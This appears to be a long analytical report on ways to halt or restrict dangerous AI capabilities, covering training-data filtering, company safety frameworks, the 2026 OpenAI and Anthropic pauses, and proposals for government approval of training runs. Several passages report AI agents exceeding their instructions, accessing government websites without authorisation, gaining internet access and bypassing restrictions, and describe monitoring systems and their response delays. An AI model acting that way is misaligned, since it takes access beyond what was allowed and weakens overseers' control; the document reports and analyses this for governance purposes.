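The researchers found that the classifier that best sorted sample documents was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it to double-check what a cheaper one had flagged. Surprisingly, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. The sample documents had come from another AI model, and real web pages may differ enough from them to mislead the classifier. A developer can find out whether a filter works only by training a model on the filtered data, but that model can be small. By contrast,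 the advisers on the hydrogen bomb could learn little without a full test.

### Finer filters in 2026

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because an otherwise harmless page may contain two dangerous sentences, and a model can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the quotations in them. In their experiment, they removed individual tokens instead. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

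The largest model trained with tokens removed was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology but did not affect other subjects.

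Rathi and Radford also tested an old objection to filtering, that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The objection applied more to document filtering, which produced a model that often refused the wrong questions.

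In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with training the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. Bringing the model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering made more difference to larger models, and so did Maiwald and colleagues. So far, this is evidence against the idea that a more capable model will work out what its developers withheld. But the largest models in both experiments were tiny compared with frontier models, which can also reason at length about a problem, so we can't conclude much about frontier models from either experiment.

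### How the knowledge can return

Leaving data out of a model's training does not prevent others from training the model on it later. Brixi and colleagues warned when they released Evo 2 that further training might get around this precaution. Maiwald and colleagues report that researchers have since restored, at modest cost, some of the excluded abilities in Evo 2 and most of them in protein models. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good training material will make such retraining harder, since the documents and questions used in their own study cost more than $200,000 to produce. Such a shortage is more plausible for weapons expertise than for genomes, most of which are public. Maiwald and colleagues think developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data.

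The option to add the excluded data later is an advantage for a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company can train without the data now and add it if the benefits turn out to be worth the risk, which makes exclusion the kind of reversible decision that Collingridge recommended. Once the parameters are public, anyone who downloads them can also choose to add the data.

A model can also use information in its prompt that was left out of its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models answered well. Genetic models may have a similar weakness, because Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that it can learn from examples in its prompt. A language model that searches the web could therefore make up for some of the missing text, although the person using it could read the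 same pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted researchers a filtered model connected to a restricted library. The company could later withdraw access to the library.

One team's decision to leave out data does not bind other developers, who may keep it. *Protein Set Transformer* is a model built to study viruses. Its developers assessed the danger themselves and judged it low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in their training data infect people. LucaVirus, described in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, is also designed for viruses. Virologists have good reasons to want such tools, and Evo 2 is of little use to them for human viruses. Leaving the viruses out of Evo 2 may still have been worthwhile, since a general model of all life reaches many more people than a specialist one.

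Outsiders often cannot tell what data a developer has excluded. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot properly judge the abilities of a model trained on a secret or state-controlled dataset. Commercial language models have a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

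### What else a developer could leave out

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered out toxic and harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with a bad request, which require no special facts.

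This distinction gives a rough way to sort other capabilities. The prospects in the table are judgements based on the experiments above, and researchers have directly tested only the first two rows.

| Capability to refuse | Data to leave out | What else would suffer | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing viruses that infect people | Genomes and proteins of those viruses | Vaccine and virus research | Good, until someone adds the data |
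| Detailed knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Specialist documents | Some ordinary chemistry and biology | Fair |
| Finding software flaws | Descriptions of known flaws and attacks | Work on defending software | Poor, because ordinary code teaches much of the skill |
| Planning long tasks | No distinct body of text | Most useful work | Very poor |
| AI research | Papers and code on machine learning | Teaching and many ordinary uses of AI | Poor |

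Chen and colleagues propose also removing papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. This might leave models less able to do so and less inclined to try. It is reasonable to hope that filtering will make them less able where a trick depends on details, such as how a particular monitoring system works. But if O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering will do little about tendencies such as the inclination to deceive or sabotage.

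Filtering out AI research would probably do little to stop a model from doing it, even though the papers and code are easier to recognise than material that teaches planning. The model could still program, do mathematics and design experiments, and those skills make up most of the work. Someone could then put the missing papers in its prompt, and a model that reads well might need little else. Removing the underlying skills would remove most of what customers pay for.

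Developers also improve programming and planning skills through reinforcement learning, which a filter on pretraining data does not affect. A company that fears recursive self-improvement would have to refuse something else, such as a larger training run, a training method or permission to do the work.

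## AI companies' own rules for stopping before or during training

Filtering training data is a decision about one capability, but the leading AI companies have also written general rules for when they will stop work on a model that has become too dangerous. Most of these rules are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to stop work if a model reaches a specified capability and specified safeguards are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

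People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on an if-then commitment, because it requires little of the company until tests show that the danger is close. The company can wait for evidence, whereas the advisers of 1949 had to judge the hydrogen bomb from forecasts. The drawback is that the company needs a model to test, so it has usually finished pretraining and paid for it by the time it learns that the model has crossed a threshold.

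### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, which mark rising risks of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong security during development and adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

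OpenAI's framework says to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done when it published the framework. The rule is therefore a moratorium, and OpenAI decides what would end it. The rule puts no capability permanently off limits, so with the right safeguards OpenAI could continue developing even a model capable of full recursive self-improvement.

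The threshold for self-improvement shows how late a test can come. A model can reach Critical in two ways. One is to become a research agent with superhuman ability. The other is to bring about a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If "several months" means three, or about twelve weeks, the number of new generations before the model met this test would be:

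12 / 4 = 3

OpenAI calls this second sign a lagging indicator and treats the first as the earlier warning.

OpenAI's framework does little to prevent a training run from starting, and it does not require anyone's approval to begin pretraining. If forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, OpenAI promises to test a checkpoint, an intermediate version of the model. It also promises extra safeguards for models it expects to reach the Critical level.

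OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can accept any remaining risk or act without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees oversees the process. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its business structure. This gives the committee more standing than most advisory panels, but under the framework it reviews management's decisions and does not have to approve them beforehand.

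In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework requires of OpenAI and what it merely encourages or allows. They found that the chief executive could still release very dangerous systems. The framework's text largely supports them. OpenAI describes its list of safeguards against misuse as illustrative, and decides for itself which ones to use and whether they are sufficient. The paper's title goes slightly too far, because OpenAI lists security practices that it "will require" for High models, including multi-factor authentication and independent audits. Those practices mainly protect a model from theft and intrusion, and do much less to make the model itself safe.

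### The rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research skills. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement, partly because of its stricter security standard, but objects that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

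Anthropic once had the firmest rule of the three. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, explaining that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

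Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic itself will do. The company's own part consists mainly of a roadmap for safety work and a series of risk reports, with provisions for outside reviewers. Anthropic has therefore moved from a rule about when to stop towards explaining its judgement in public. Readers can criticise the reasoning in a risk report, but can no longer point to a fixed promise that the company has broken.

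| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | Forecasts can trigger extra safeguards; since September 2026, guidelines call for a written safety argument before frontier reinforcement learning | Capability levels apply once there is a model to test | A roadmap of planned safety work, not tied to one training run |
| During training or before internal use | Tests at a checkpoint if forecasts justify them; safeguards during development at Critical | Tests for warning signs; a review before large-scale internal use of some models | Risk reports; since November 2026, a plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
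| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Google's own governance bodies | Anthropic's leadership |
| Capabilities ruled out entirely | None | None | None |

### When a competitor goes ahead without safeguards

Each company has also considered what it would do if a rival were less careful. The argument for allowing weaker safeguards in that case rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent fewer attacks but still make that model less useful to legitimate customers.

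OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

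These restrictions are real, but they tie OpenAI's minimum standard to the conduct of a less careful company. If two developers adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards until it was only slightly more careful than the other. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause, because its advisory group already considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A halt at Critical ends when safeguards meet a certain standard, so lowering that standard would shorten the halt.

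Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy also addresses competitors, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that promise, Anthropic would have no obligation to delay if its leaders thought it was behind, however dangerous they considered its model.

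### What OpenAI paused in August and September

OpenAI's rule for Critical models had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when the company concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI was also dealing at the time with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

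OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It examined each type of job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no start date, while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

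OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under new security requirements, while "a significant number" of other jobs remained on hold until engineers could move them to safer systems. This response was looser than "halt further development" suggests, though OpenAI could reply that it had only preliminary evidence in early August and was specifying the necessary safeguards as it went. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after it began to suspect that Astra had reached that level.

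The new safeguards used automated monitors to examine the models' internal activity, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the job. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detected a problem.

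On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, and announced stronger safeguards for the model's release. The threshold had changed how OpenAI developed and released the model, but had not led the company to give up the capability.

A second pause followed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In August, OpenAI had begun to separate risky research jobs from the internet more strictly, so those controls were either incomplete or inadequate. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites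 without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

During this pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A company may find it hard to decide against building such a capability earlier in development, because customers want a model that keeps trying when a task is difficult. The same persistence can lead the model to bypass a restriction.

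### A gate before reinforcement learning

OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before OpenAI continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

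An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in detail:

1. The team responsible for the run writes an argument covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond.
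3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

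This procedure can stop further development, and in one respect it is stricter than the review of pathogen research that the US government introduced in 2017. Officials in the 2017 review could only advise the funding agency, whereas each of OpenAI's reviewers can refuse approval. The dissenting report resembles the critics' study of the Kalkar reactor, except that all the writers work for OpenAI. But the review comes after pretraining, so the reviewers decide how to develop a model that already has most of its general knowledge. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines.

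By mid-November OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Under the measures it describes, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Unless a problem triggers an automatic stop, someone still has to decide to give that order.

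### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay was mainly to allow time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

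He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is plausible. A company with a lead of three months, or about 13 weeks, would use up nearly half of it:

6 / 13 ≈ 46%

Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the delay was due to caution, since developers also postpone training runs for ordinary technical reasons. But Amodei had little reason to exaggerate the role of caution to investors, because Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier and shareholders do not usually welcome product delays.

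Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait delays one use of the model but doesn't change its capabilities. Amodei presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The wait gives staff time to test a model before it influences its successors, but its effect on speed is modest. Suppose AI were producing a new generation every four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's example. If no other work could go on during the wait, each generation would take six weeks, and progress would continue at this fraction of its former pace:

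4 / 6 ≈ 67%

The two-week wait would slow the cycle by a third but not stop it, and it makes even less difference while new generations still take months. Its main value may be that it sets a point when someone has to decide whether to let a model do AI research, since Anthropic could later lengthen the wait or make its end depend on test results.

### Halts, delays and decisions not to build

The events of 2026 differ in what prompted them and in how far the work had already gone.

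| Announced in 2026 | What the company held up | What prompted it | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: research jobs with access to code or the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Halt after an incident |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning | The incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Partly a halt, partly a precaution |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Lack of evidence that the model would behave safely | Mainly a delay before the run |
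| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | Halt after an incident |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about the finished model | Delay before release |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | Planned work on security and alignment | Delay chosen in advance |
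| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Worry about recursive self-improvement | Delay chosen in advance |

A halt after an incident is the easiest to justify, because the company can identify what went wrong and stop until it has fixed it. But it is also the least reassuring, because it works only if the first serious failure is visible and small enough to survive. A delay chosen in advance does not depend on such luck, but it requires managers to give up time and money for a danger that has not appeared, with no obvious way to know when they have waited long enough.

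In each of these cases, the company postponed something it still intended to do, rather than deciding not to build it. OpenAI's safety arguments put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as the warning against mirror bacteria did, but only for one training run at a time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, that the question is "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

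### Why a company might restrain itself

The best argument for letting companies set their own stopping rules is speed. A company sees the results of its own tests before anyone else and can stop a run the same day, without waiting for a law or a public inquiry. OpenAI halted risky research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face incident. By contrast, the US government paused dangerous virus research in 2014, three years after the experiments that had caused the dispute.

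Amodei also believes that one company's restraint can spread to others, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but OpenAI's framework provides some independent support. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

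Voluntary rules can also lead to binding ones. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Amodei now proposes legislation for frontier developers. But the existing laws do not yet set conditions that developers must meet before training. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian and European rules. Its procedures apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

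### The company as its own judge

The same people who would benefit from a new model decide whether it is too dangerous to build. The Federal Aviation Agency, which both promoted and judged the supersonic airliner, relaxed its targets when the design missed them. AI companies can likewise rewrite a rule before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic gave up its original promise to pause before its models reached the capabilities at which a pause would probably matter most. It may have had good reasons, and fixed thresholds written in 2023 were bound to become outdated. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it at any time.

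The companies have begun to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors make it harder for a company to hide or ignore a bad result, but they do not make the decisions. The vetoes in OpenAI's training guidelines belong to its own executives.

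Outside judges might not be enough either. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises plans that would require a company to convince independent auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. A company can also do harm without deploying anything, for example if thieves steal its research methods. OpenAI's gate partly addresses the risk of stopping too late, since it comes before reinforcement learning rather than before release, but it does little about harm that doesn't depend on deployment.

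Westover's other objection, which applies to reviewers inside or outside the company, is that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies might end up proceeding as before with "a stamp of approval". That outcome is less likely if reviewers treat a weak argument as a reason to refuse. A veto lets them do so, but an executive needs unusual confidence or independence to use it against a profitable project. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to change the incentives by making a senior leader directly responsible for each run's safety argument and including safety in that leader's performance review, though the company still sets the standards for the review.

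## Proposals for government approval before training

Because companies can change their own rules for when to stop, some researchers, legislators and AI executives want a government to be able to refuse them permission to proceed. A few want developers to need permission before they start training a frontier model. As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States required permission before training.

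### What the law required in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires developers of very large models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it promise not to go ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable, but the companies themselves decide which risks are unacceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules still cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

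California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Outside audits are optional. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue and the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, which the law firm Davis Polk lists as disclosures, published risk documents and incident reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

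An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have regulated more of the development process. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, but not a permit. Industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that the shutdown requirement is absent from newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

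A 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden required companies to report plans to train AI models above a certain size, but the government reversed it in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Federal testing is now voluntary. In 2026, the White House called for a programme led by the National Security Agency to evaluate models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the legal researcher Bullock.

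The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors may persuade a company to delay a training run, but they have no legal power to stop one.

### A bill that waits for imminent harm

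In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing a draft bill to members of Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

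Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company and its models. The company could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on their findings. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The company could presumably appeal the judge's order.

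Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June, at short notice and without any law written for AI, the government had used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using two finished Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, after the government lifted the restrictions.

The draft bill could do little about a training run that had not begun, because a model that does not exist can hardly pose an imminent threat and evaluators would have nothing to test. Anthropic said the bill represented the policy framework it published in June, but the reported grounds for blocking a model were also narrower than the risks in that framework. Quartz (2026) listed four kinds of catastrophic risk in the framework, including "AI-accelerated AI development itself", but the draft bill gave the government no power to block a model on that ground.

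The October draft also shifted the burden of proof from developers to the government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had written in June that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high standards of safety. Under that proposal, a developer would have had to show that its model met the standard, whereas the October draft would have required the government to show that a catastrophe was close.

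### Amodei's five principles

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, interpret this pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown to begin. Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

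His second essay, in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes much of the outline in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The law would require developers to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the evaluators inside each company would check whether its controls worked as described.

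The government could also block training, internal use or release if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The proposal goes well beyond the October draft because it covers training and does not require imminent harm. But developers could still train without approval unless officials intervened. When training began, officials would have little evidence except the company's own forecast.

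The speed limit would apply after training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of this rule.

Critics doubt that the waits would buy much time. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. If every wait simply added to the total, the delay would be:

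6 × 14 = 84 days with Anthropic's wait

6 × 90 = 540 days with the longest wait that Amodei suggests for the start

These calculations assume that research stops during each wait, but a company would continue its research with its previous model. Lifland used a more detailed forecasting model and estimated that the law would cause smaller delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

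In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The forecasts are very uncertain, but it makes sense that postponing one training run would cause less delay than barring a company from using its best model for research. The company can continue its other research during the postponement, whereas the ban would slow all of its research somewhat.

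### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier models were under consideration by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

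The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to controlling development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The government could also hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on the inputs used to build a model. If those limits covered computing power, they could prevent a training run from starting, even though the draft does not require a permit for each run.

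The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. A company that trains one or two frontier models a year could finish as many as three before then. The bill is also far from certain to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor.

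Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban instead of a review. TechSpot reports that his bill would outlaw superintelligence and send developers who ignored the rules to prison for 20 years.

### Permission for each large run

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system that a government could tighten in steps. At first, a company would only have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case covering the capabilities and risks it expected, its security, and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run would not take place unless the regulator was assured that the risks were low enough.

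The review would apply to training runs above a threshold of computing power, which Belfield sets at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps a computer performs in training. The threshold is a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which often become apparent only after training. The government could refuse advanced chips to companies that did not take part, and auditors could send coded challenges to randomly selected chips to check for undeclared runs.

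The scheme, like any limit on scale, relies on computing power remaining the main source of progress. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the scheme.

### One training run through the strictest scheme

Hastings-Woodhouse designed a stricter system for a single AI project controlled by the US government. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse each stage. With no other American project, the board could refuse without letting a domestic competitor take the lead.

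Suppose the project plans a run with ten times the effective computing power of its last one, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. The proposal requires a supermajority for decisions to proceed but does not fix its size. Suppose it is two-thirds, and that the board has five members, like the nuclear safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model:

5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3, so four members must agree

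Two members could therefore stop the run. It would go through these stages:

1. Before pretraining, the technical team presents a safety case, including a plan for emergencies. A separate team estimates the probability of each kind of catastrophe if the run goes ahead. Both have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier models.
2. During pretraining, the team reports to the board at set increases in computing power. If it reports at every doubling, it does so at two, four and eight times the previous level. Any technical employee who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt the run through one designated colleague. A written justification follows within about an hour, and if lower levels cannot settle the matter, the board decides whether to resume.
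3. After pretraining, the team presents a second safety case before it starts further training. It can now include tests of the model itself.
4. Before internal use, the board votes again. It can allow the model to work on safety research and forbid it to work on making AI more capable.
5. The team needs another vote whenever it wants to give the model new powers, such as access to the internet.

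If the board applied the rules strictly, the run would probably fail at the first vote. Like Westover, Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a much more advanced model, and concludes that pauses will likely be necessary. Until the science improves, the procedure would work as a moratorium, unless the board accepted weaker arguments and gave the empty approval Westover warned about.

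The proposal sets no deadline for a vote, so the project must wait until the board decides. The board's decision is final for the team, although individual employees can object through a protected channel and appeal if a panel rejects their concerns.

### An international halt

Lifland thinks domestic rules cannot make the risk very small, because that would take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

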